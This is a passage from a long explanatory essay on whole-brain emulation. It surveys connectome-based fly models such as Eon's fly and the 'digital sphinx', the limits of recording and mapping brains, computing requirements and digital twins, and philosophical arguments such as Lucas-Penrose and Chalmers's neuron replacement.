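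This objection is hard to answer for the walking, but it probably goes too far for the feeding. In Shiu's experiment with shuffled connections, sugar almost never activated MN9, the neuron that starts the feeding in Eon's fly. With random wiring, Eon's fly might therefore have walked up to the banana and not eaten it. This is some reason to think the real wiring helped choose the behaviour, even though it did not produce the movements. Nobody outside Eon can check this because, as Троицкий вариант notes, the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the system by autumn 2026.

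Eon has partly conceded the point about the word "uploaded". Shiu told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was not a "full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also said the company had partly wanted to show that the field was exciting and no longer science fiction. Andregg defended the word in The Verge, saying he does not think of uploading as all or nothing. If so, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body, and readers can learn very little from the word.

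### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a deliberately absurd response, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and made the body walk.

The body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of what the neurons do in a worm. They left the connections between the worm's neurons unchanged. Then they trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the network for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

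The sphinx walked very realistically, with the right joint movements and coordination between the legs. Yet a worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can copy an animal's behaviour without copying its biology. In the terms used earlier, the sphinx simulates a walking fly but does not emulate any animal.

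The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, which would make its fly very similar to the sphinx. Eon instead says that its controllers learned by imitation and that its engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand. It mentions reinforcement learning only as another way to set those links. The difference may be partly one of wording, since the sphinx's reinforcement learning was itself training in imitation. But the two accounts do conflict over the links between brain and body, and nobody can settle that without published code. Eon's description is first-hand and more specific, so it deserves more weight. If it is correct, the sphinx does not show what is wrong with Eon's fly, because the sphinx's trained network could learn to use whatever activity the worm's neurons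 produced, whereas Eon's fly relied on neurons with known roles. Neither model, however, needed its connectome to generate the movements of walking.

The sphinx suggests a control experiment for anyone who claims that a connectome produces a behaviour. They should replace the connectome with a random network of the same size, train everything else in the same way, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory made this point to The Transmitter. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network might have made Eon's fly walk as well.

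Brunton and colleagues write that a random network could have done the worm's job equally well, but they did not test one. In the public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, a referee asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and some other simple system in the worm's place. Two of the referees suggested that the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm, since worms move by rhythmic wriggling and flies walk with a rhythmic gait. If so, a random network would do worse, and the sphinx would not be quite as meaningless as its makers say.

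One of these referees also asked how the team could have told that the model was useless if they had not known it from the start. If they had put a fly's connectome in the middle and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and many readers would have believed in the model. The random-network control would have helped, but only by showing that the connectome contributed something. To find out whether the model works for the same reasons as a fly, researchers have to examine the model's neurons, for example by silencing the same neuron in the model and in a live fly, as Shiu and colleagues did.

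A trained model can still be useful if it is tested on data that played no part in the training. The makers of the visual model that Eon borrowed, who included Turaga, fixed its connections according to the connectome and trained the remaining settings on detecting motion. They never fitted the model to recordings of neurons, yet its predictions of neural activity agreed with about two dozen independent studies, according to Троицкий вариант. The wiring and the task together were enough to predict much of what the neurons do, at least in one well-understood part of the brain.

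### The male fly and the video games

On 3 September 2026 *Cell* published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons, including those of the nerve cord, which FlyWire's map of the female brain lacked. It was the first such map of a male, but a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton had already published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. That team found that many behaviours are controlled by local circuits near the body parts involved, without a single command centre in the brain. This makes the nerve cord particularly useful to modellers, who can now try to produce walking from the fly's own circuits, where Eon had to use ready-made controllers.

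Within days of the map's release, hobbyists had made simulated flies play Doom, Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Any network with inputs and outputs, even a random one, can take in arbitrary data and produce decisions if a programmer decides which outputs count as "turn left" and which as "fire". Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, is therefore too generous in writing that such projects validate the map's usefulness by showing that a mapped brain can do this.

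Mineault looked at the source code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on one song and could not play others, which suggests it had mostly memorised the song and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, so the added network could have produced the behaviour without it. Still others changed the connectome's own connection strengths through training, so they no longer matched those derived from the fly. Mineault enjoyed the projects as a way to interest the public, but he says that running the full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

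The Doom project, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, made more use of the fly's biology. His program converts each frame of the game into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons and translates the resulting activity into moves. When the player's character gets hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies form many of their memories. Real flies learn to avoid things through this circuit. Wormuth told The New York Times that his simulated fly had killed an enemy but that he did not think it had learned that this was the point of the game (reprinted in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker*, 2026). According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an earlier version failed his tests for a conditioned reflex, and he warns that there is still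 no evidence that the current one learns to survive longer.

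## What stands between these models and a human brain?

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) defined emulation and set out a roadmap for achieving it. Zanichelli and colleagues compared the field in 2025 with the field in 2008 and found large gains in recording living brains, mapping their structure and running models of them. Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand, while microscopes have gone from a few thousand to about a million. Scientists now have complete wiring diagrams for the fruit fly as well as the worm, and a single graphics processor can run a model of an insect-sized nervous system.

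Most of the remaining difficulty comes from size. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and some methods that work in a small brain cannot work in a large one, regardless of funding.

### Recording a living brain

A modeller needs recordings of neural activity to set the values that a wiring diagram leaves open, and more recordings to check the finished model. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. The closest attempts covered about half the neurons in the worm and about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which are transparent and have around 100,000 neurons.

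Even these recordings miss most of the detail. They rely on calcium imaging, in which scientists alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. Calcium enters when the neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike. Microscopes that cover nearly the whole zebrafish brain take only one to four pictures a second. Spikes are far briefer than the gap between pictures, so a burst of them can look like a single glow. Other proteins respond directly to voltage and can show individual spikes, but they sit in the cell's thin membrane and give off little light. Brighter illumination would help, but it damages the cells. One team used voltage-sensitive proteins to follow just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex for about 20 minutes, at 400 pictures a second.

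In mammals, the main physical limit on imaging the brain is that its tissue scatters light. An ordinary fluorescence microscope can image to a depth of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. A two-photon microscope uses infrared light, which scatters less, and makes a molecule glow only when two photons reach it at almost the same time, which happens mainly at the point of focus. Together, these allow imaging to 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres but heat the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, and these microscopes cannot image the deeper parts of even a mouse's brain.

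Two-photon and three-photon microscopes also scan the tissue point by point. When scientists record more neurons, each neuron gets less of the laser's time and power, so they must accept a noisier signal or fewer images per second. The recordings of a million mouse neurons ran at two images per second and covered about 1.4% of the brain's neurons.

Electrodes can pick up single spikes at any depth, but only from cells close to them. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that covering a whole human brain this way would take too many implants to be feasible and damage the tissue too much. During brain surgery on eight patients, one team recorded 596 neurons in total and at most about 100 at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. An fMRI scan covers the whole brain without surgery, but each cubic millimetre averages over tens of thousands of neurons. The signal also takes about ten seconds to rise and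 fall, so when someone is listening to speech, more than 20 words can affect a single image.

The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s, and faster since optical methods arrived. At the historical rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 80 years, even if physics allowed it. Zanichelli and colleagues call full coverage of a human brain at single-neuron resolution "permanently out of reach". "Permanently" is a strong word for a judgement about known methods, but the more speculative methods they describe would not cover a human brain either. One is "neural dust", implants less than a tenth of a millimetre across that would signal a neuron's activity by changing how they reflect ultrasound. Zanichelli and colleagues think ultrasound methods might one day record whole brains as large as a mouse's.

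A human emulation will therefore probably have to be built without a complete recording of brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues propose instead to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then to infer the activity of a human brain from its structure.

### Mapping the wiring

Structure is easier to measure in one respect, because scientists can preserve a dead brain, then slice and photograph it over as many years as they need.

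The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. This is 0.00007% of a brain. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had to correct the software's mistakes, which took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. The first release included only 104 fully corrected cells. At 3.5 hours each, correcting a brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million working years.

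Images of a whole human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. If each picture element is a cube 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them, which at 2 bytes each take up 2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Compression might help a lot, as one method shrinks such images by up to 128 times while still allowing neurons to be traced. The images also matter less once software has extracted the wiring, which takes up far less space.

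Cost has fallen faster than anything else. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the zebrafish's 100,000 neurons costs about $10 million, compared with about $5 million for the worm's 302. Mapping a human brain at the same rate would still cost $8.6 trillion.

The next target is the mouse, and estimates of the cost of mapping its brain differ enormously. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. The Asimov Press essay's own estimate is $100 million and about five years. Divided among 70 million neurons, the Wellcome estimate comes to $100 to $300 per neuron,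 and the newer one to about $1.40.

The newer estimate assumes that three recent inventions will work on a whole mouse brain:

- Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until the brain is 20 times its normal size. Light microscopes, which are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, can then make out the connections.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour. If software loses a fibre in one place, it can recognise the same colour further on.
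- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, does most of the proofreading. Asimov Press gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. A whole mouse brain would take nearly 7 million hours at that rate, so the plan also needs a great deal of proofreading to happen in parallel.

All of this is plausible, but the demonstrations so far are small. E11 Bio, the nonprofit that developed the barcodes, tested them on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, where they made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. A whole mouse brain is about 45,000 times bigger than that sample. Another team has imaged entire expanded mouse brains in a day per colour, but at a resolution much too coarse to trace every connection. Researchers quoted in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect the mouse connectome to take another 10 to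 15 years, which seems a safer guess than five.

If the $100 million estimate is right, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion at the same price per neuron, or about $270 billion at the same price per unit of volume. These sums are huge but not absurd for a group of governments. However, the barcodes may not work in humans. E11 Bio uses viruses to make a mouse's neurons produce the barcode proteins, and only living neurons can do that, so a human donor would have to receive the viruses throughout the brain before dying.

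### Computing power

Computing is the obstacle closest to a solution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers both point neurons and neurons divided into five compartments. If a human neuron needs the same, the totals for 86 billion neurons are:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
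|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 0.026 exaFLOP/s | 0.34 exaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

Today's largest supercomputers are exascale machines, which perform at least 1 exaFLOP/s, so they are already fast enough. The memory required would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest current GPUs, which hold 288 gigabytes each. The Fudan team used 14,012 smaller GPUs.

Raw speed is only part of the problem. Every spike has to reach thousands of other neurons, many on other processors, so the machine may spend much of its time moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks. The CerebroSim run on LineShine is consistent with this, since it sustained only about 0.024 exaFLOP/s on a machine capable of more than 1 exaFLOP/s.

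Simulating a human neuron may also take more memory and computation than simulating a mouse neuron. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and if the number is near the top of that range, the memory estimate is probably too low. Human cortical neurons also tend to have longer and more elaborate branches, which may take more compartments to model. If computation rises in proportion to the number of compartments, using 500 per neuron instead of five would raise the high estimate to 34 exaFLOP/s. However, one comparison found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synapses than those in mice, which is some evidence in the other direction.

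A slower machine would still be useful for research. A model that takes a minute to simulate a second can be as accurate as one that runs in real time, though it could not hold a conversation or control a robot.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Even with a perfect human connectome and a computer big enough to run it, researchers would still have to choose a strength for every synapse and a set of electrical properties for every neuron. An electron microscope shows the size and position of a synapse, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine its effect.

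A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why this matters. Suppose that neurons A and B each receive an input of 10 from outside and that each inhibits the other with strength w. Their firing rates, a and b, settle where

a = max(0, 10 − w × b)

b = max(0, 10 − w × a)

If w is 0.5, both neurons settle at a rate of about 6.7. If w is 2, any small difference between their rates grows until one neuron fires at 10 and the other is silent. The circuit then works as a simple memory, because it stays in whichever state it reached first. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, and only the strength of the synapses differs.

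A recording helps to choose between these possibilities. If A fires at 6.7, then w must be 0.5, and scientists can work this out without recording B. If they have a wiring diagram, they can therefore infer a good deal about a brain's other neurons by recording only some of them. How many they would have to record depends on how closely the activity of the recorded neurons determines that of the rest.

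But recordings do not always reveal the value of w. If A fires at 10 and B is silent, w could be any number above 1, because all of them produce the same activity. To find the true value, an experimenter has to interfere with the circuit, for example by gradually increasing the input to B. B will start to fire once its input passes 20 if w is 2, or 30 if w is 3. A model with the wrong value would match every recording of the undisturbed circuit but fail when something unusual happened.

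Different settings can produce similar activity in a brain model, a problem neuroscientists call parameter degeneracy. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the neuroscientist Eve Marder, raise it against the Blue Brain Project. The project's models produced activity resembling that of real tissue, but other settings could have done the same, so the resemblance did not prove that the settings were right. The same is true of any brain model tuned until its output looked correct.

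A connectome makes the necessary experiments much more manageable in flies. With 140,000 neurons, there are about 20 billion possible pairs of sender and receiver, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them have a synapse between them. In 2024, Pospisil and colleagues proposed measuring only these roughly 2 million pairs, using optogenetics, in which light switches genetically altered neurons on or off. The proposal assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, but Randi and colleagues found that this was often untrue in the worm.

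Nobody can do this in a living person. Optogenetics requires altering the genes of neurons and getting light deep into the brain, and the methods doctors use, such as magnetic stimulation and implanted electrodes, affect large groups of neurons at once. But scientists can inject current into single human neurons in slices of tissue that surgeons have removed. If neurons of the same type behave similarly from one person to the next, a few thousand such measurements might stand in for billions. They would give only the typical strength of each kind of synapse, though, and a person's memories presumably depend on how particular synapses differ from it. To recover those differences, scientists would have to infer a synapse's strength from its size and proteins.

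### Which details matter

The circuit above had one unknown number per synapse. A model of a real brain may have many more unknowns, because neurons also influence each other through gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections, and through hormones and neuropeptides. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain. Glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, may also affect signalling.

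Experts disagree about how much of this an emulation needs. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on wiring diagrams, told the McGovern Institute that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Some of his colleagues think data on neural activity are enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics. The Asimov Press essay argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and some cells that are not neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which details are necessary and say modellers and experimenters will have to settle this together.

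A connectome made with an electron microscope contains little information about molecules. With expansion microscopy, scientists can label about 20 proteins in the same tissue, but they have to choose them before they know which ones they need. If they map a mouse brain for $100 million and later learn that they needed a different protein, they may have to start again with another mouse.

For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, fish and flies before spending heavily on mammals. A modeller could then remove one detail at a time and see whether the predictions get worse. Davy Deng, another student in the same MIT laboratory as Brown, also favours starting with the worm. He wants to supplement its wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

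A weakness of this plan is that a detail might matter in humans but not in worms, or the reverse. For instance, most worm neurons do not spike, so studying worms would not show how precisely an emulation must time its spikes. Flies and fish would help with that, but neither has a cerebral cortex, so researchers would still have to use mice to test whether the lessons carry over to mammals.

### Digital twins

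Some researchers start instead from measurements that doctors can already make in living people. They use these to build a digital twin, a model of one individual that they update with new data. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2026. They argue that measurement limits such a model more than computing does, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They propose grading brain models by how much biological information constrains them, rather than by how many neurons they contain. On that scale, the Fudan simulation is only a partial counterpart of a brain, despite its 86 billion neurons.

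Zhang and colleagues expect twins of human brains to be hybrids. Electron microscopy would supply exact wiring for a few small regions, statistics would fill in the cell types and connections elsewhere, and MRI would provide the individual's overall anatomy. This is sensible for medicine, where a model may only need to predict how a patient will respond to a drug. It would not produce an emulation, because statistical rules about connections fail the test that Zanichelli and colleagues set. Only a twin needs constant updating, however. An emulation could start from a single snapshot of a brain and then change through its own experience, if its makers had got the rules of plasticity right.

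Existing twins are much coarser than this. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a study of 6,986 people that represented each brain as 90 connected regions. The researchers adjusted each model until its simulated fMRI signal matched the person's scan. In a comparison covering 2,018 people, the personalised models fitted the scans 12% better on average than models of a whole group. Again, much of this agreement comes from fitting. The grey matter volume of each region provided more independent evidence, because the researchers had not used it in the fitting. It correlated with the model's setting for how excitable the region was, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.27.

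The most ambitious project of this kind is at Stanford. The Transmitter reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. In the first of ten experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. Each volunteer will do this once in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and once wearing magnetic sensors, which track it by the millisecond.

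The team hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and the volunteers' behaviour will reach a finer resolution than either recording (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). They call this the "super-resolution" hypothesis, which they have not yet tested, and suggest that the result could rival recordings from inside the brain.

At least one brain model has revealed things that its training data did not directly contain. In 2025 another Stanford-linked team trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the resulting digital twin of one mouse could predict the type and location of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The team confirmed these predictions with electron microscope images of the same mouse's brain.

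However, the mouse recordings showed individual neurons, whereas each measurement in the human project will combine the activity of thousands of neurons or more. A vast number of different activity patterns could produce the same total, which makes this a much worse version of the two-neuron circuit problem. Requiring the model to perform the volunteers' tasks will rule out some of those patterns. A task requirement helped greatly in the fly vision model that Eon borrowed, but that model also had the fly's wiring, which nobody has for a human. The hypothesis is therefore more likely to hold for differences between small patches of cortex than for single neurons. The team plans to test the model on new conditions, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models, which should show whether the extra detail is real.

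### Too little data or the wrong approach

Nobody has emulated a brain larger than a fly's, or even fully emulated the fly's. One common explanation is that the field lacks people and data. Another is that building a brain from its parts is the wrong approach.

The field is small. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation directly, and Zanichelli and colleagues count no more than about 5,000 even when they include researchers in neighbouring areas. Funding is also unreliable. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme to map brain connections, but changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 apparently affected one of the main projects, a $33 million plan to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. Where scientists did get the data, progress followed quickly. Shiu and colleagues published their model in the same year as the fly connectome it depended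 on.

The worm is the best argument for the other explanation, because neither a lack of computing power nor the cost of mapping can explain the failure to emulate it. The Human Brain Project is a further warning, because it did not produce an emulation despite having a great deal of money and many scientists.

Both examples are weak evidence against emulation from complete data, because nobody has had complete data for any animal. The worm's wiring was available, but the strengths of its synapses and the signals that travel outside them were not, and scientists have still recorded only about half of its neurons at once. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate a brain whose wiring nobody had measured. These failures are good evidence against relying on wiring alone and against building large models before collecting the data.

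More people and money would therefore help, but only if they went into the right measurements. Existing methods could collect the missing data for a worm or a fly. A mouse connectome depends mostly on money and on whether the new mapping methods work at scale. A human emulation also needs a reliable way to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and more funding does not guarantee that such a method can be found.

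The worm could provide a fairly cheap test. Scientists could measure its wiring, its chemical signals and the effect of each neuron on the others, then build a model from all of this. If the model still could not predict what a worm does next, the case that the approach itself is wrong would be much stronger.

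## Could emulating a human brain be impossible?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think they need no experiment on worms, because they have arguments that emulating a human mind is impossible.

Emulating a human brain could be impossible in three senses. Perhaps no computer of any size could reproduce what a brain does. Perhaps a computer could, but people will never manage to collect the data or do the calculations. Or perhaps people could do it but will never choose to. A better microscope might refute the second claim but wouldn't affect the first, and the third depends on what people want.

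### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for impossibility in principle comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel took any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic and showed how to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued from this as follows:

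1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

If the Lucas-Penrose argument is correct, an emulation could never do everything that a mathematician can, because it would run on a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument would also rule out any other machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans.

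The third premise is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning proves only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms, but the system in a brain emulation would be a program with trillions of numbers in it, and nobody could check that everything it would ever assert is consistent. Its assertions probably wouldn't be consistent, since an emulated mathematician would make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, as other mathematicians do. The computer's arithmetic could still be perfect, just as a mathematician's neurons obey the laws of physics even when she gets a proof wrong. Turing had already answered a similar objection in 1950, noting that logicians had proved limits for machines but nobody had proved that people are free of them.

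The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument and later tried to repair it. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning powers. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. She therefore knows that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, is sound too. From this she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F cannot capture all of her reasoning powers.

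Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that the mathematician is a formal system. However, her certainty that her own reasoning is sound can cause a contradiction without that assumption. Suppose Alice is certain that everything she can prove is true, and she considers the sentence "Alice can never prove this sentence". If she could prove it, it would be true, and then she couldn't prove it. She has therefore proved that she can't prove it, which is the sentence itself. The sensible conclusion is that both Alice and Penrose's mathematician should be less certain of their own soundness.

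Few logicians accept the argument in either form, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". Gödel did not think his theorems alone refuted the view that the mind is a machine.

The note also points out that Penrose's ideas about quantum physics are a separate matter. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate, and that this process requires a change to present-day quantum mechanics. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The usual reply is that a delicate quantum state survives only while it is isolated from its surroundings, and in warm, wet tissue, collisions with water molecules and ions quickly destroy it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such states in the brain would last at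 most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10 to 100 microseconds, but even this is shorter than a spike.

Longer-lived quantum states would not be enough to support Penrose's argument. An ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer does, although it may take far longer, so a brain that worked as a quantum computer could still be emulated, but with a great deal of computation. Penrose's argument also depends on the new physics, and physicists have found no evidence of it.

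### Chaos and noise

Another argument is that rounding errors would make an emulation diverge from the original brain. Digital computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, whereas the voltages in a brain vary continuously. If a brain is chaotic, the tiny differences caused by rounding would grow exponentially.

A difference that starts at size e and doubles every T seconds grows to e × 2^(t/T) after t seconds. Standard computer arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, and an error that small becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 53 doublings. If errors in a brain model doubled every 50 milliseconds, the emulation would stop matching the original in under three seconds. Using twice as many digits would add only about three seconds.

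The calculation is correct, but a brain could not meet this standard either. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and synapses often fail to release their chemicals when a spike arrives. A chaotic brain returned to exactly the state it was in a minute ago would soon do something slightly different. An emulation therefore has to reproduce the range of things a brain might do and how likely each one is, but it need not follow a single path. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the rule becomes x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), noise), and the emulation needs the same f and the same kind of noise. Similarly, a climate model can correctly predict that July will be warmer than January, even though meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next July.

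Noise also limits how much precision is useful. If a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and fluctuates randomly by about 0.1 millivolts, other cells can distinguish roughly 1,000 levels at any moment. Ten binary digits can represent those levels, and standard computer arithmetic uses 53.

This reply assumes that what matters about a person survives the noise. There is good evidence that long-term memory does. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients can still remember their lives when they wake up. Those memories evidently don't depend on the precise activity that the cooling interrupted.

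The reply also covers only errors that behave like noise. If a modeller makes a synapse 10% too strong, the error pushes in the same direction at every spike, and many such errors could give the emulated person a different temperament or the wrong memories. This is a serious problem, but it comes from inaccurate measurement and would arise even in a brain without chaos.

### Living tissue and consciousness

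A brain is also alive. Its neurons burn sugar, repair themselves and depend on the rest of the body, and some people conclude that thought is impossible without metabolism.

Metabolism certainly affects how neurons behave, since a brain short of sugar or oxygen soon works badly. But a model can include sugar and oxygen as extra variables. Experts have not settled how many such variables it needs.

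In the worst case, emulating a human brain would require too much computing to be practical. Zanichelli and colleagues' high estimate for a human brain, 0.34 exaFLOP/s, assumes five compartments per neuron. If each neuron instead needed a billion separately modelled molecules, and each molecule took as much computing as a compartment, the total would be about 70 million exaFLOP/s. Emulation could still be possible in principle, and nobody has shown that so much detail is necessary.

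Some people who say a brain can't be emulated mean instead that simulating a process doesn't reproduce its physical effects, just as a model of metabolism burns no sugar. The philosopher John Searle made this point about simulation in general in 1980, when he observed that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them. He thought that the brain's biology produces consciousness and understanding much as the stomach's biology produces digestion. On his view, a program could reproduce the whole pattern of a brain's activity without producing consciousness or understanding.

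Searle's point bears on whether an emulation would be conscious, but not on what it could do. A brain controls the body mostly through nerve signals, and a computer can send equivalent signals to a muscle or a robot. Searle's best-known example assumes that the behaviour can be reproduced. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules that let him answer written questions as well as a native speaker, and argued that the man would still not understand any Chinese.

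The philosopher David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that an emulation would be conscious. His argument imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips:

1. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. So the person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experiences.
3. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly with one particular neuron or fade gradually.
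4. A sudden loss is implausible, because one neuron is too small a change.
5. Gradual fading is implausible too, because a rational person with hardly any experience left would sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever.
6. So consciousness probably survives the replacement, and depends on how the brain's parts interact rather than on what they are made of.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the first step. He argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, a view he calls biological naturalism and set out at length in 2025. He thinks a brain, unlike a computer with its software and hardware, has no clean division between what it does and what it is made of. For example, some neurons may fire partly to clear their own metabolic waste. To replace such a neuron perfectly, a chip would need its own metabolism, which ordinary chips don't have.

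Seth has found a real gap in Chalmers's argument, which assumes that perfect replacement is possible, though the gap matters less for emulation. A modeller can calculate how waste builds up in a neuron and when this makes the neuron fire, so the model can send the right signals without having any waste to clear. Seth would reply that simulating a metabolism is not the same as having one, which is Searle's point about the rainstorm. But neither Seth nor Searle has shown that a model could not reproduce the brain's behaviour.

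People often treat the two questions as one. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that people might one day emulate a whole brain if consciousness comes mostly from how the brain's parts work together. Uploading a conscious person may well require that condition, but emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it doesn't, because it involves only causes and outputs.

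How people should treat an emulation would still depend heavily on whether it is conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give moral consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own. A human emulation would probably meet that standard even if Searle and Seth are more likely to be right than Chalmers. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

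### A theorem about learning from behaviour

The more common practical objections concern measurement, mainly that nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a mathematical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows so fast as situations become more complex that no realistic amount is enough.

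They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they are not arguing that emulation is impossible in principle. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

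Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by a margin, ε(n), that does not shrink too quickly as the situations get more complex, and she doesn't have to find such a program every time.

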